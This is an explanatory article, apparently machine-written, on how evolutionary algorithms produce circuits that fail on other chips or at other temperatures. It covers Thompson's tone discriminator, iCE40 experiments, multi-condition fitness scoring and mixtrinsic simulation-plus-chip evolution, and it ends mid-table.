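# Methods for making evolved hardware robust across devices and operating conditions

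## Why an evolved circuit can fail on another chip or at another temperature

Evolved hardware, often called evolvable hardware, is electronic circuitry designed by an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate designs and keeps those that score best. Researchers began applying such algorithms to circuits in the early 1990s, and in many experiments they tested every candidate on a real chip. The search could then use any physical effect that raised a candidate's score, including effects no human designer would rely on. The resulting circuits can be small and unusual, but they can also stop working on another chip of the same model or when the room warms up.

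An operating condition is one combination of chip, position on the chip, temperature, supply voltage and load. The operational envelope is the set of operating conditions in which a circuit has to work. A circuit is robust if it keeps the required behaviour throughout that envelope without any change to its configuration. Portability is the narrower property of working on a chip, or in a simulator, other than the one on which the search took place.

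### The evolutionary loop

Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes the best-known experiment in the field, a search for a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. The circuit had to hold its output at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other, without a clock or external timing components. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip of logic cells whose functions and wiring are set by a configuration file. Each candidate circuit was encoded by a genotype, a string of 1,800 bits that configured a 10 × 10 corner of the chip.

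To test a candidate, the apparatus reset the chip, loaded the 1,800 bits and played ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone in a random order. An integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. From these readings the computer worked out the candidate's fitness, the score that decides whether it survives:

fitness ∝ | k₁ Σ iₜ (1 kHz bursts) − k₂ Σ iₜ (10 kHz bursts) |

Here iₜ is the integrator reading for burst t. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that copied its input to its output would score zero.

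After testing all 50 candidates, the algorithm copied the best one unchanged into the next generation. It bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with the top candidate expected to leave twice as many offspring as the median one. Pairs of parents exchanged stretches of their bit strings with a probability of 0.7, and mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per genotype. At about five seconds per candidate, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

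This is intrinsic evolution, in which each candidate runs on a physical chip. In extrinsic evolution, candidates run in a simulator instead. Some groups have used both methods, and have worked with hardware finer-grained than an FPGA. A field-programmable transistor array (FPTA) lets the configuration connect individual transistors, whereas an FPGA provides ready-made logic cells. The array that Langeheine, Meier and Schemmel used at the University of Heidelberg has 16 × 16 transistor cells. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Stoica, Keymeulen and colleagues built a transistor array partly to compare evolution in simulation with evolution on the chip. A simulator includes only the effects that its programmers modelled, so an extrinsically evolved circuit can fail when it is first run on a real chip. An intrinsically evolved circuit has already worked on a real chip, but perhaps on only one.

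### What differs between one test and the next

No two chips of the same model are physically identical. Manufacturing introduces small differences, called process variation, in features such as the doping of the transistors and the thickness of the copper tracks (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021, *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*). These differences change how fast signals travel and the voltage at which a transistor switches. They also occur within a single chip, so a configuration moved from one corner to another uses slightly different components and has different neighbours.

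Temperature changes resistance, capacitance and signal delay together. It also varies across a chip. In *Exploiting nonlinear oscillator dynamics for on-chip thermal sensing*, Aparicio-Téllez, Garcia-Bosque and colleagues (2026) note that this local variation can affect the performance of ordinary FPGA designs, and they use oscillators on the chip to measure temperature. Changes in supply voltage also speed up or slow down the transistors. Whitley and colleagues report that earlier evolved circuits had come to depend on humidity and nearby FM radio stations as well.

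The load on the output is easier to overlook. Anything connected to the output pin draws current and takes time to charge, which can affect a circuit working close to its limits. Thompson kept an oscilloscope and the integrator connected to the output pin throughout his run, so every score came from a circuit driving both.

A chip's past use also affects how it behaves. Over years, its transistors age and their switching points drift, which no test lasting seconds can reveal. More immediately, the previous candidate may leave charge on internal wires, and a circuit with feedback loops can start from that leftover state. A candidate might then score well only because of the one tested just before it. Thompson's reset before each configuration guarded against this.

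Conventional digital design handles most of these differences with rules that give every signal time to settle to a clear one or zero before other parts of the circuit use it. Thompson left those rules out to see what a search could do with the full physical behaviour of the silicon.

### Why selection leaves a hidden dependence in place

A search that tests candidates in only one operating condition ranks them by their fitness in that condition and has no other information about them. Suppose that candidates A and B score equally in the test, but A would also work on a chip ten degrees warmer, while B would fail there. Both can expect the same number of offspring. If B scores a fraction of a per cent higher because of some quirk of the test chip, it can expect more offspring than A.

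A search can produce fragile circuits without any bias towards fragility, because the circuits that work in c₀ include many that fail elsewhere in the operational envelope, as well as all those that work throughout it. How many fail elsewhere depends on the hardware and the task, and only experiments can determine the number.

Evolution likewise doesn't select for any other property that the score leaves out. Thompson's formula takes an absolute value, so the score is the same whichever tone produces the high output, and late in his run the best circuit switched from one tone to the other. The Bell Labs paper *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) describes a search for circuits that would oscillate at a chosen frequency. The evolved circuits met the fitness goal by aliasing a harmonic of that frequency, which exploited how the test sampled the output.

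Variation during testing favors circuits that tolerate it, even when the variation is unplanned. During Thompson's run, the temperature of the chip's case varied by about 5 °C either side of 31.2 °C. A candidate that survived for many generations had to keep scoring well as the temperature changed, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range.

### The tone discriminator moved, heated and cooled

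Far enough outside that range, the circuit began to make errors. At 31.2 °C, its output stayed at 5 volts for any input above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for any input below 1.6 kHz, and flickered between the two voltages for inputs in between. The two test tones, 10.4 and 1.04 kHz, were well outside this flickering band. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb. The output for the higher tone began to drop to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time, which means that the upper edge of the band had risen from 4.5 kHz to above 10.4 kHz. When he cooled the chip to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, the output for the lower tone showed brief pulses up to 5 volts.

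These failures are mild, since the circuit still gave the right answer most of the time. Thompson did not find them surprising. With no clock, the circuit's only measure of time was the natural behaviour of its components, and that behaviour changes with temperature. His three measurements place the upper limit of perfect operation between about 36 and 43 °C and the lower limit between about 23.5 and 26 °C.

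To test whether the circuit depended on the piece of silicon it evolved on, Thompson loaded the final population into a completely different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previously fittest candidate lost about 7% of its fitness. Another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new region, and 100 more generations there restored perfect performance. He then moved this new population back to the original region. The candidate that had been best in the second region lost fitness, but another member of the population performed perfectly.

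The 1997 paper discusses whether the circuit would work on a second chip, but the only evidence it gives is this move within one chip. In a later trial, the circuit performed worse on another FPGA of the same type that had not been used in the evolution. The 7% loss came from a change of position alone, and it is much smaller than the complete failure on other chips that popular accounts sometimes describe.

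### Tests on current FPGAs

Experiments of this kind became difficult when Xilinx withdrew the chip family that Thompson had used. Its configuration format had been public, while later FPGAs mostly had undocumented or encrypted formats. In 2015, independent engineers made such experiments easier again by publishing the format of a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley and colleagues used it to test whether the sensitivities seen on the older chips also occur on newer ones.

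They first built a circuit by hand, without evolutionary search. They linked the logic blocks in the chip's central column into a ring oscillator, a loop in which a circulating signal produces a steady frequency. They loaded the same configuration onto four boards at a room temperature of 20 °C and let each reach its normal working temperature. The four chips ran at 9.503, 9.912, 9.538 and 9.365 MHz, a spread of about 6%. Since the design was simple and identical on every board, the spread comes from the chips themselves.

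Next they evolved an oscillator on one chip, aiming for a slow pulse on the scale of a millisecond. The fitness test counted how often the output rose past 2 volts in one second and scored circuits by how close that count was to the target. It did not check whether the pulses were evenly spaced. In the best circuit, the output stayed at a high voltage and dipped at irregular intervals, and its measured frequency strayed from the target by up to 100 Hz.

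This circuit gave no measurable output on two of three other chips of the same model. On the third, it produced a different waveform at about 30 kHz (± 5 kHz), roughly thirty times too fast. Differences between chips that shifted the hand-made ring's frequency by a few per cent were apparently enough to stop the evolved circuit's output or make it behave quite differently.

Temperature had an equally strong effect on the original chip. At 62 °C the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude, and then the output fell to 0 volts. The evolved behaviour returned once the chip had cooled. When Whitley and colleagues refrigerated the chip to 7 °C, the proper output appeared only after several minutes, once the chip had warmed to near its usual operating temperature.

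These observations come from one evolved circuit on four chips, and it was already unsteady on the chip where it evolved. Whitley and colleagues call the observations minimally sufficient to confirm the effect. The Bell Labs oscillators, from two decades earlier, support them, since their frequencies also depended on temperature and on the physical piece of silicon. But the evidence comes from a narrow kind of task. Oscillators and a tone discriminator without a clock all have to measure time by the delays in their own components, and those delays vary between chips and with temperature. A circuit whose task involves no timing might well be less affected.

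*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes a newer version of the tone discriminator, evolved on an iCE40 in a set-up that allows over 130 times more reconfigurations per second than earlier approaches. Speed matters for robustness because each operating condition added to the fitness test requires another measurement of every candidate. Whitley and colleagues needed about 3.5 seconds just to load a configuration, and they could not save time by sharing the population among several boards of the same model, presumably because the same candidate would score differently on each.

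### One design for every condition, or a new one for each

There are two ways to deal with a circuit that fails on another chip or at another temperature. One is to find a robust circuit, meaning a single genotype g for which F(g, c) is high enough under every condition c in the envelope. The other is to readjust the circuit for each condition, which requires only that some genotype work in each one. Because this requirement is weaker, readjustment may work where no robust circuit exists, or may give better performance in each condition than a single compromise genotype could.

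Whitley and colleagues argue that extrinsic methods dominate because manufacturers need designs that do not depend on the individual device and can be reproduced by the million. They also consider it wasteful to ignore each chip's imperfections, since a search might find uses for some of them. A manufacturer that wants to exploit these imperfections must fit a configuration to each device.

Thompson readjusted his circuit in this way when he moved it across the chip. Another 100 generations in the new region restored perfect performance there, but the best resulting circuit was no more robust than its ancestor: it too lost performance when moved back to the original region. With 50 candidates per generation and five seconds per test, the readjustment took about seven hours, and the tone generator and integrator stayed attached to the chip throughout.

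## Testing fitness on several chips and at several temperatures

The most direct way to evolve robust circuits is to test every candidate in several operating conditions and base its fitness on all the results. Gordon and Bentley, in *Evolving Hardware*, contrast this with the approach of human designers, who usually get robustness by following rules about how a circuit may be built. Such rules require some knowledge of what robust circuits look like. Where nobody has that knowledge, as with circuits that exploit a chip's analog behaviour, evolution has to infer it from examples, and each test condition is one example.

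### Five chips at the limits of an operational envelope

Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, tried the method on his tone discriminator, which had lost accuracy when he moved it elsewhere on the chip, warmed it or cooled it. He defined the operational envelope using influences that changed the circuit's performance. Gordon and Bentley list seven: temperature, power supply, fabrication variations, chip packaging, electronic surroundings, output load and the circuit's position on the FPGA. Packaging affects how a chip sheds heat and how its pins behave electrically.

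Whitley and colleagues describe the apparatus, called the Evolvatron, as an artificial environment that exposed candidate circuits to controlled stresses during evolution, in the hope that the final circuit would tolerate them. It used five different FPGAs, which Thompson kept at the limits of the operating envelope. He continued evolving the final population of the earlier single-chip run under the new tests, rather than starting from random circuits.

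Testing only at the temperature limits saves a great deal of work, but it assumes that a circuit that works at both limits also works between them. In the original tone discriminator, the band of frequencies in which the output flickered moved upwards as the chip warmed. If the band moves steadily, a circuit that classifies both tones correctly at the coldest and hottest settings will also do so at every temperature in between. But a circuit with feedback loops could oscillate only at intermediate temperatures, and tests at the limits would not detect this. Gordon and Bentley note that nothing guaranteed robust behaviour throughout the operating envelope.

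They report that a level of robustness nevertheless evolved in four out of five cases, and conclude that the varied tests were enough to produce circuits that generalized well on this family of FPGAs. They do not explain what a case is. If it is a chip, the final circuit still fell short at one of the five settings it had evolved under. If it is a separate run of the search, one run in five failed to produce a robust circuit. Either way, they give no success rate for chips that were not used in the search, which is what a manufacturer would most want to know. The result is good evidence that selection under varied conditions can repair a fragile circuit, but weak evidence about how well the repaired circuit would work on other chips or in other conditions.

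### A clock that evolution could use or ignore

In a similar experiment, described in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, Thompson and Layzell (2000) tested candidates under a range of conditions from an operational envelope and also supplied a 6 MHz oscillator signal. Evolution could connect this clock to the circuit or leave it unconnected.

The evolved circuit used the clock. Gordon and Bentley report that it also behaved exactly as it did on the chip when the researchers simulated it in PSpice, a circuit simulator, using a digital mode that treats signals as ones and zeros and leaves out most of the underlying physics. The circuit therefore stayed within the digital abstraction, the design rules under which a circuit can be treated as logic whatever its analog details, although nobody had required it to. By contrast, a PSpice simulation of the original tone discriminator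 never reproduced what the chip did.

A clock would probably help because a circuit could time the tones by counting clock cycles. Half a cycle of a 1 kHz tone lasts 3,000 cycles of a 6 MHz clock, and half a cycle of a 10 kHz tone lasts 300. If the clock is steady, those counts are the same on every chip and at every temperature. A circuit that times the tones by the delays in its own components gets a different answer on each chip. The clocked circuit therefore has an advantage in a test on five chips, even though both kinds can score equally well in a test on one.

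The evolved circuit was still unlike one an engineer would design. Its simulated waveforms contained many transients, short-lived signals that conventional circuits allow to settle before the output is read. Gordon and Bentley infer that evolution can find some useful circuits within the digital abstraction that top-down design methods would miss.

It is harder to tell how much of the change came from the varied tests, because the original experiment had neither the tests nor the clock. A search with a clock available but only one chip might also have produced a digital solution, because counting is an easy way to measure time. Running that search as a control would separate the two explanations.

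### Turning several scores into one fitness

Let F(g, c) be the fitness that genotype g earns in operating condition c, and suppose that the apparatus tests n conditions, c₁ to cₙ. To rank the population, the algorithm needs a single number for each genotype. It can take the mean, the worst score, or the mean over a few conditions drawn at random:

mean: M(g) = (1/n) Σ F(g, cᵢ), summed over all n conditions

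worst case: W(g) = the smallest of F(g, c₁), …, F(g, cₙ)

random sample: S(g) = (1/k) Σ F(g, cᵢ), summed over k conditions drawn at random from the n

Gordon and Bentley do not say which rule the experiments used to combine scores across chips, but the choice can reverse the ranking of two circuits. Suppose circuit A scores 0.95 on four chips and 0.20 on a fifth, while circuit B scores 0.78 on all five. A's mean is (4 × 0.95 + 0.20) / 5 = 0.80, so a search that uses the mean ranks A above B. A search that uses the worst score ranks B higher, because A's worst score is 0.20 and B's is 0.78.

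Averaging over more chips does not remove this preference. If A fails on one chip out of n, its mean is 0.95 − 0.75/n. With four chips the mean is about 0.76, and B wins. With twenty it is about 0.91, and A wins easily. The more chips A works on, the less its one failure lowers the mean.

Scoring a candidate by its worst case follows directly from the definition of robustness, but it can guide a search poorly early in a run, when every candidate may fail completely in the hardest condition. A candidate that scores 0.60 on four chips and zero on the fifth then has the same worst-case fitness as one that scores 0.30 on four and zero on the fifth, although the first is a better starting point. Their mean scores, 0.48 and 0.24, distinguish them.

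The worst-case score is also more sensitive to noise. If a circuit is equally good in all five conditions and each measurement has a random error with standard deviation σ, the lowest of the five readings is on average about 1.16σ below the true value. Its standard deviation from one round of tests to the next is about 0.67σ, compared with 0.45σ for the mean. A search that uses the worst case will therefore select a lucky circuit over a better one more often than a search that uses the mean.

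A compromise is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. Circuit A's five scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, and B's are all equal. Subtracting a tenth of the standard deviation gives 0.77 for A and 0.78 for B, which puts B narrowly ahead. The multiple is arbitrary, and it determines how much average performance one gives up for consistency.

That decision should depend on what happens to a device that fails. A manufacturer can test finished chips and discard those on which the circuit does not work. If losing one chip in five is acceptable, circuit A is the better product, because the other four score 0.95. A chip that is sold, however, has to work at every temperature it meets in use. It therefore makes sense to take each chip's worst score over temperature, voltage and load, and then either average those scores over the chips or count the chips that pass.

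Random sampling requires fewer tests. With k = 1 and a new draw in every generation, each candidate needs only one test per generation, as in an ordinary search. But the average of S(g) over many draws equals M(g), so sampling tolerates rare failures just as the mean does, and it also adds noise. For example, circuit A outranks B in four generations out of five.

A's long-term fate depends on whether the algorithm retests surviving candidates. If it retests them in each generation, A has only an 11% chance of avoiding the bad chip for ten generations (0.8¹⁰). If it keeps the score from the first test, A can hold an undeserved 0.95 for as long as it survives. Keeping each candidate's lowest score so far would bring the method closer to scoring by the worst case, although the candidate's offspring would start with no earlier scores.

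### The cost of the additional tests

The time that a search spends on testing is

T = P × G × K × (t_load + t_test)

where P is the number of circuits in the population, G the number of generations and K the number of conditions tested one after another. The two times in brackets are those needed to load a configuration and to measure the result.

Whitley and colleagues evolved 50 circuits for 100 generations, and each upload took about 3.5 seconds. Loading alone takes 50 × 100 × 3.5 = 17,500 seconds, or about 4.9 hours, on one chip. Testing five conditions in turn raises this to about 24 hours. The table compares these figures with ways to reduce the time. The last two rows are worked examples with assumed proportions.

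| How the 50 circuits are tested over 100 generations | Loading time |
|---|---|
| One condition | 4.9 hours |
| Five conditions in turn | 24.3 hours |
| Five conditions on five chips, loaded simultaneously | 4.9 hours |
| One condition for 80 generations, then five in turn for 20 | 8.8 hours |
| Five conditions in turn, but only for the 40% of candidates that pass the first | 12.6 hours |

The formula omits the time a chip takes to warm up or cool down. If a chip needs five minutes to settle, taking it through five temperatures for every candidate would add about 87 days to the run. Testing the whole population at one temperature before moving to the next would reduce the delay to about 42 hours, which is still longer than the loading time. Using five chips, each kept at its own temperature, avoids this delay, which is a practical reason to use a machine like the Evolvatron even where a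 single adjustable chip could produce the same conditions.

Testing on parallel chips also avoids the problem that kept Whitley and colleagues from sharing a population among several boards. A search for robustness tests every candidate on every board, so all candidates face the same tests. The differences between boards provide the variation that the fitness test needs. This requires five boards, each with its own measuring equipment, and each generation takes at least as long as the slowest board needs.

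Testing fitness this way on current hardware would require some engineering. *BitstreamEvolution*, an open-source toolchain for evolving circuits on the Lattice iCE40, has installation instructions for one FPGA and one Arduino microcontroller, which measures the FPGA's output. Its configuration file has a single entry for the microcontroller's connection. The instructions recommend 10 to 50 circuits and 50 to 500 generations. With 50 circuits and 500 generations, at 3.5 seconds to load a circuit and one second to count its pulses, a run takes about 31 hours on one board and about six and a half days in five conditions tested in turn.

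Faster loading helps only if loading takes up much of the test time. In the original tone-discriminator experiment, each candidate took five seconds to test, essentially all of it spent playing ten half-second bursts of sound. Testing each candidate under five conditions in turn would have lengthened the run from two or three weeks to between ten and fifteen. Loading configurations instantly would not have prevented this delay, but playing the same tones to five chips at once would have.

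Another way to save time is to introduce the conditions in stages. The search tests circuits in one condition until some can perform the task, and only then tests them in others. Thompson's experiment worked this way, starting with a population that had already evolved to tell the tones apart on one chip. Staging also eases the problem with worst-case fitness early in a run, because most candidates can already do something useful when the hard conditions are added.

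The early generations may commit the population to a mechanism that works only in the first condition. Evolution must then modify or abandon that mechanism, and the generations spent refining it are partly wasted. For example, a tone discriminator based on the delays of one chip might need a completely different design to work on five. The four successes out of five suggest that evolution could usually make the change in this case, but only a comparison with searches that used all five chips from the start would show whether staging saved time overall.

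A staged search should add new test conditions while keeping the old ones. Gordon and Bentley draw this lesson from experiments in which Stoica and colleagues evolved existing circuits further at extreme temperatures. The circuits recovered their function at those temperatures, but after 200 generations a population of 50 often performed worse under standard conditions, where it had previously worked perfectly. The fitness test no longer included standard conditions, so selection did not remove mutations that harmed performance there.

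The method in the final row of the table uses a filter, because many candidates fail for reasons unrelated to the operating condition. Whitley and colleagues found that a random circuit very probably scores zero, often because nothing connects its logic to the output pin, and they had to sample a few dozen before they found one with any fitness. A circuit with no connection to the output will score zero on every chip, so one test is enough to reject it. If fitness is the worst score across all tests, the filter can also reject candidates that score above zero. A candidate's worst score cannot rise with more tests, so the apparatus can stop testing it once that score drops below the level needed to survive.

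### Which dependences varied testing removes

Varied testing removes a circuit's dependence on a property of the test set-up, such as the switching delay of a particular cell or the voltage of the power supply, only if that property varies enough between tests to lower the circuit's score. If the property has the same value in every test, a circuit that depends on it can earn exactly the same scores as one that does not, and no method of combining the scores can distinguish the two.

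Component delays differ from chip to chip, so testing on five chips penalizes a circuit that needs one particular delay. The iCE40 oscillator that gave no output on two of three other boards would have scored badly if the fitness test had included those boards. Position on the chip is just as easy to vary, by loading the same circuit into different regions, and researchers have also done this on transistor arrays.

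Testing on more chips will not correct a fault in the measurement if the experimenter measures every chip in the same way, as is usual. In *Evolving oscillators in silico*, a fitness test on more chips would still have rewarded aliasing if it had sampled them at the same rate. Whitley and colleagues suggest that their oscillator may have pulsed irregularly because a one-second test was too short to enforce a steady rhythm. If so, the remedy is a longer test or one that measures the spacing of the pulses. Testing on more boards would have favoured circuits that pulse irregularly on all of them.

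Much else in a laboratory stays the same from one board to the next. The boards may share a power supply, a tone generator and a type of measuring equipment that draws the same current from every output pin. They may all be a few months old, although the finished product has to last for years. All five chips may come from the same production batch and so be more alike than chips made a year apart. An experimenter who suspects that one of these things matters can vary it, which is how the seven dimensions of Thompson's envelope came about, but an influence that nobody has noticed will probably stay constant.

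It is sometimes right for a circuit to depend on a property that all the tests share. The circuit evolved in Thompson and Layzell's experiment used a clock. If the clock frequency was the same in every test, the circuit was free to rely on it, and a different frequency would presumably upset its timing. This dependence is much easier to accommodate than one on the delays of a particular piece of silicon, because a manufacturer can put an accurate oscillator on every board. Choosing the test conditions therefore involves deciding what the circuit may depend on as well as what it must tolerate.

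Even for properties that do vary, five chips are a small sample. If a circuit fails on a fraction p of all the chips a factory produces, the probability that it works on n randomly chosen chips is (1 − p)ⁿ. A circuit that fails on 10% of chips has a 59% chance of passing on all five. Testing must cover 29 chips to have a 95% chance of catching such a circuit, and 299 chips to have the same chance of catching one that fails on 1% of them.

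These figures apply to a circuit that was not selected using the chips in the sample. A search that tests thousands of candidates on the same five chips favours circuits that work well on those five, some of them by luck. The final circuit's scores on those chips therefore overstate how well it will work on others, and an unbiased estimate requires chips that the search never used. The same holds for temperatures and voltages. If the search tests at 0 and 60 °C, a measurement at 30 °C provides much more new information than another at 60 °C.

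A small set of chips can be more informative if the chips are chosen carefully. Whitley and colleagues ran their ring oscillator on four boards, and two of them differed in frequency by less than 0.4%. A search that used only those two boards would have tested circuits against hardly any variation in speed. An experimenter with fifty boards could measure each one with a ring oscillator, which takes minutes, and build the fitness test around the fastest and the slowest. This guarantees variation only in speed, and chips of equal speed may still differ in other ways.

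### Whether a few conditions can stand for the whole envelope

The main objection to varied testing is that the number of combinations grows too quickly. If each of the seven dimensions in Thompson's envelope had only two limits, there would be 2⁷ = 128 combinations of limits. At 4.9 hours per condition, testing all of them in turn would take almost 26 days for a run of only 100 generations. Five chips at five fixed settings would cover only five of the 128. Larger circuits would take even longer to test, since they usually need more generations and longer tests. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, say that training under every conceivable operating environment is unrealistic.

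Whether this is fatal depends on how much testing under one condition helps the search find circuits that work under the others. Results from a related problem, testing a logic circuit on only some of its possible inputs, are discouraging. Gordon and Bentley describe experiments in which Julian Miller and Peter Thomson tried to evolve two- and three-bit multipliers from part of the truth table, the list of correct outputs for every input. The resulting circuits did not give correct answers for the missing inputs. Drawing a new random set of inputs in every generation did not help either, which suggested that the population retained little of what earlier tests had selected for.

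Gordon and Bentley point out that incomplete testing failed with inputs but succeeded with operating conditions, so a circuit evolved on five chips may work on a sixth. Work by Imamura, Foster and Krings, which Gordon and Bentley also discuss, suggests a likely explanation. Each row of a multiplier's truth table carries its own share of the information about the task, so a search gets no information about rows it never tests. Incomplete tests work better when the data are highly redundant, as real images and signals are.

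Chips of the same model are highly redundant in this sense, because the task is the same on all of them and their components differ by modest amounts. A circuit that can tolerate a fast chip and a slow one can probably tolerate a chip of medium speed. A few well-separated conditions should therefore cover most of an operating envelope, at least where the circuit's behaviour changes smoothly with speed, temperature and voltage. This is less likely to hold for circuits with feedback and no clock, which most need help with robustness, because their behaviour can change abruptly.

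Testing also takes less time if the search, which has to test thousands of candidates, uses only a few conditions and the full set is kept for a final check of a handful of circuits. Testing five finalists in all 128 combinations requires 640 uploads, which take less than 40 minutes at 3.5 seconds each, not counting the time needed to change temperatures and other settings. Stoica and colleagues followed this plan in a study that relied partly on simulated conditions, and Gordon and Bentley report that some, but not all, of the final circuits passed the complete set of tests. The final check cannot make a fragile circuit robust, but it shows which circuits are fragile and identifies conditions worth adding to the next search.

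Some operating ranges may be too wide for any single configuration. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes space missions whose electronics must work below −220 °C or above 470 °C, and proposes circuits that the hardware can redesign and reconfigure in place. A less drastic option is to divide the temperature range into bands and evolve a separate circuit for each. This makes each circuit's fitness test easier, but the device needs a thermometer, memory for all the configurations, and control electronics that can switch between them and work over the whole range.

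## Testing circuits both in simulation and on the chip

Engineers who do not understand how an evolved circuit works cannot predict from its success on five chips whether it will work on a sixth. They would usually check with a simulator, but this does not help if the circuit fails in simulation, as Thompson's original tone discriminator did. In *Mixtrinsic Evolution*, Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen (2000) therefore proposed running some fitness tests in simulation and others on a chip during evolution, with selection favouring circuits that do well in both.

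### Failures in both directions

The need for this became clear a year earlier, when Stoica, Keymeulen and colleagues evolved the same kind of circuit in two ways in *Evolutionary experiments with a fine-grained reconfigurable architecture*. One search tested candidates on a supercomputer running SPICE, a widely used circuit simulator, and the other tested them on chips. Both searches aimed for an output current that rises and falls in a bell-shaped curve as the input voltage increases. Each chip held one transistor-array cell with eight transistors and 24 programmable switches, so a genotype for one chip needed only 24 bits.

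Both searches found circuits that worked in the setting where they evolved, and some of the simulated runs rediscovered a design that engineers already knew. Of the other solutions, the few that the group checked from the SPICE search failed on the chip, and those evolved on the chip did not produce the curve in SPICE.

The switches probably explain much of the difference. Each switch is a transistor with a resistance of tens of ohms when on and megaohms or gigaohms when off, so it leaks a little current even when off. Some circuits evolved in simulation contained transistors whose control terminals were connected only through these leaks. SPICE treated the switches as simple resistors, but on the chip they behaved as active components. Stoica and colleagues suggest thinking of the cell as 32 transistors rather than eight transistors joined by 24 switches.

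Yet the circuits evolved on the chip also worked on other chips from the same production batch, with no significant differences. A circuit can therefore fail in simulation and still work across chips, if it relies on an effect that all the chips share but the simulator leaves out. A search that also requires success in simulation will reject such a circuit, but an engineer can analyse the circuit it produces instead.

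### Model, simulator and measurement

Stoica and colleagues attribute the mismatch between simulation and chip to the hardware model, the simulator and the test equipment.

Models of hardware are often incomplete because researchers simplify them to run faster or lack details of fabrication. Hardware also changes after it has been modelled. A model fitted to a chip at room temperature is less accurate when the chip is hot or after radiation has altered its transistors.

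The simulator can fail even when the model is good. SPICE solves differential equations numerically, and sometimes reaches no solution until an engineer adjusts the starting values. Nobody does this for each of the thousands of candidates in a search, so a good circuit might score badly because of a numerical failure. The equations also require initial conditions, such as the charge on internal parts of the circuit, which may be unknown.

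On the chip, the test equipment affects the result. Instruments load the circuit they measure, signal generators and converters add artifacts, and a delay between the input and the recorded output can make a correct response look wrong. Charge left by the previous candidate also affects the result, particularly in circuits with floating gates, which are transistor control terminals without a proper connection. Some of these circuits did well when tested in rapid succession with other candidates, but worse when tested alone. A simulation can start every candidate from the same state, so including simulated tests should make it harder for a circuit that relies on leftover charge to be selected.

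### Testing every circuit both ways

The simpler version, called combined evolution, tests every candidate in the simulator and on the chip, then averages the two scores:

F(g) = ½ F_chip(g) + ½ F_sim(g)

To score well both in simulation and on the chip, a circuit has to rely on effects that exist in both. An effect peculiar to one test chip, such as a slow transistor in one corner, improves only the chip score. The experimenter can also give the two scores unequal weights.

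Averaging the simulation and chip scores can still favour a circuit that does well in one test and poorly in the other. The same problem can arise when a search averages over several chips, and using the lowest score guards against it in both cases.

Combined evolution is also slow, because every candidate must be simulated. In the bell-curve experiment, Stoica and colleagues estimated that evolution took about 5 seconds on the chip and 20 minutes on the supercomputer, so running both tests one after the other would lose almost all of the chip's speed advantage. The gap was wider on an ordinary computer. Stoica (2005), in *Evolvable Hardware for Autonomous Systems*, puts evolution on JPL's chips at more than 10,000 times the speed of SPICE on a late-1990s PC.

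### Sending each circuit to one test or the other

Complementary evolution saves time by testing each candidate only once per generation, on the chip with probability P or in the simulator with probability 1 − P. At P = 0.5, the 20-minute search would take about 10 minutes, and at P = 0.9, about 2 minutes. The experimenter can change P during a run.

No candidate has to pass both tests in one generation, but each descendant is again assigned to one of the tests at random. Suppose a lineage works only on the chip and dies out as soon as one of its members is tested in simulation. With one descendant per generation and P = 0.5, the lineage has a 0.5¹⁰ chance of lasting ten generations, or about 1 in 1,000.

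Real lineages branch, so some copies may reach the chip while others go to the simulator. To allow for this, suppose that a circuit's expected number of offspring is proportional to its score. A portable circuit scores 1 in both tests, while a chip-only circuit scores 1 on the chip and s in simulation. Relative to the portable circuits, the expected number of chip-only circuits then changes in each generation by a factor of

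r = P + (1 − P)s

With P = 0.5 and s = 0, r is 0.5. If the population starts with 29 chip-only circuits and one portable one, the expected numbers are about equal after five generations (29 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.9). After ten generations, there is about one chip-only circuit for every 35 portable ones. The same calculation applies to circuits that work only in simulation, with P and 1 − P swapped.

The formula also shows that the method can be slow to remove chip-only circuits. If such a circuit loses only a fifth of its score in simulation, s is 0.8 and r is 0.9. Its numbers relative to the portable circuits fall to 35% of their starting level after ten generations and 4% after thirty, so a mild mismatch can last for most of a short run. Raising P to 0.9 to save time also gives an r of 0.9 for a circuit that fails completely in simulation, because it is rarely tested there. Circuits that work only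 in simulation would disappear much faster at that setting, since their r would be 0.1.

For selection to work, the population must also contain a portable circuit. Otherwise, circuits that work only in simulation or only on the chip compete with each other, and those that happen to be tested where they work leave the most offspring. The algorithm must also retest the circuits it keeps, as with random sampling of chips.

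A difference in scale between the two tests can also bias selection. If equally good circuits score higher in simulation than on the chip, a candidate gains an advantage just by being tested in simulation. Combined evolution avoids this by testing every candidate both ways.

### Rewarding a mismatch

Stoica and colleagues also describe a divergent form of mixtrinsic evolution, which favours circuits that work on the chip and fail in simulation. It tests every candidate both ways and uses either of these scores:

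ratio: F_chip / F_sim

sum: F_chip + 1 / F_sim

The purpose is to find circuits that exploit physical effects missing from the model. In preliminary experiments, the circuits worked on the chip and responded badly in the simulator, as intended. These circuits are poor candidates for a robust product, but they could help an engineer discover what a model leaves out.

Both formulas can favor poor circuits when the simulated score is close to zero. A poor circuit that scores 0.2 on the chip and 0.01 in simulation has a ratio of 20, twice that of a perfect circuit that scores 1.0 on the chip and 0.1 in simulation. The sum is 100.2 for the poor circuit and 11 for the perfect one. Requiring a minimum chip score would prevent the search from rewarding circuits merely for failing in simulation.

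### An AND gate from one cell

Stoica and colleagues demonstrated the convergent forms, which reward agreement between chip and simulator, by evolving an AND gate, a logic circuit whose output is high only when both inputs are high. They used a single FPTA cell, whose 24 switches have about 16.8 million possible settings. Each run had 30 individuals and lasted 30 generations, so it tested at most 900 different circuits.

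| Method | Runs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
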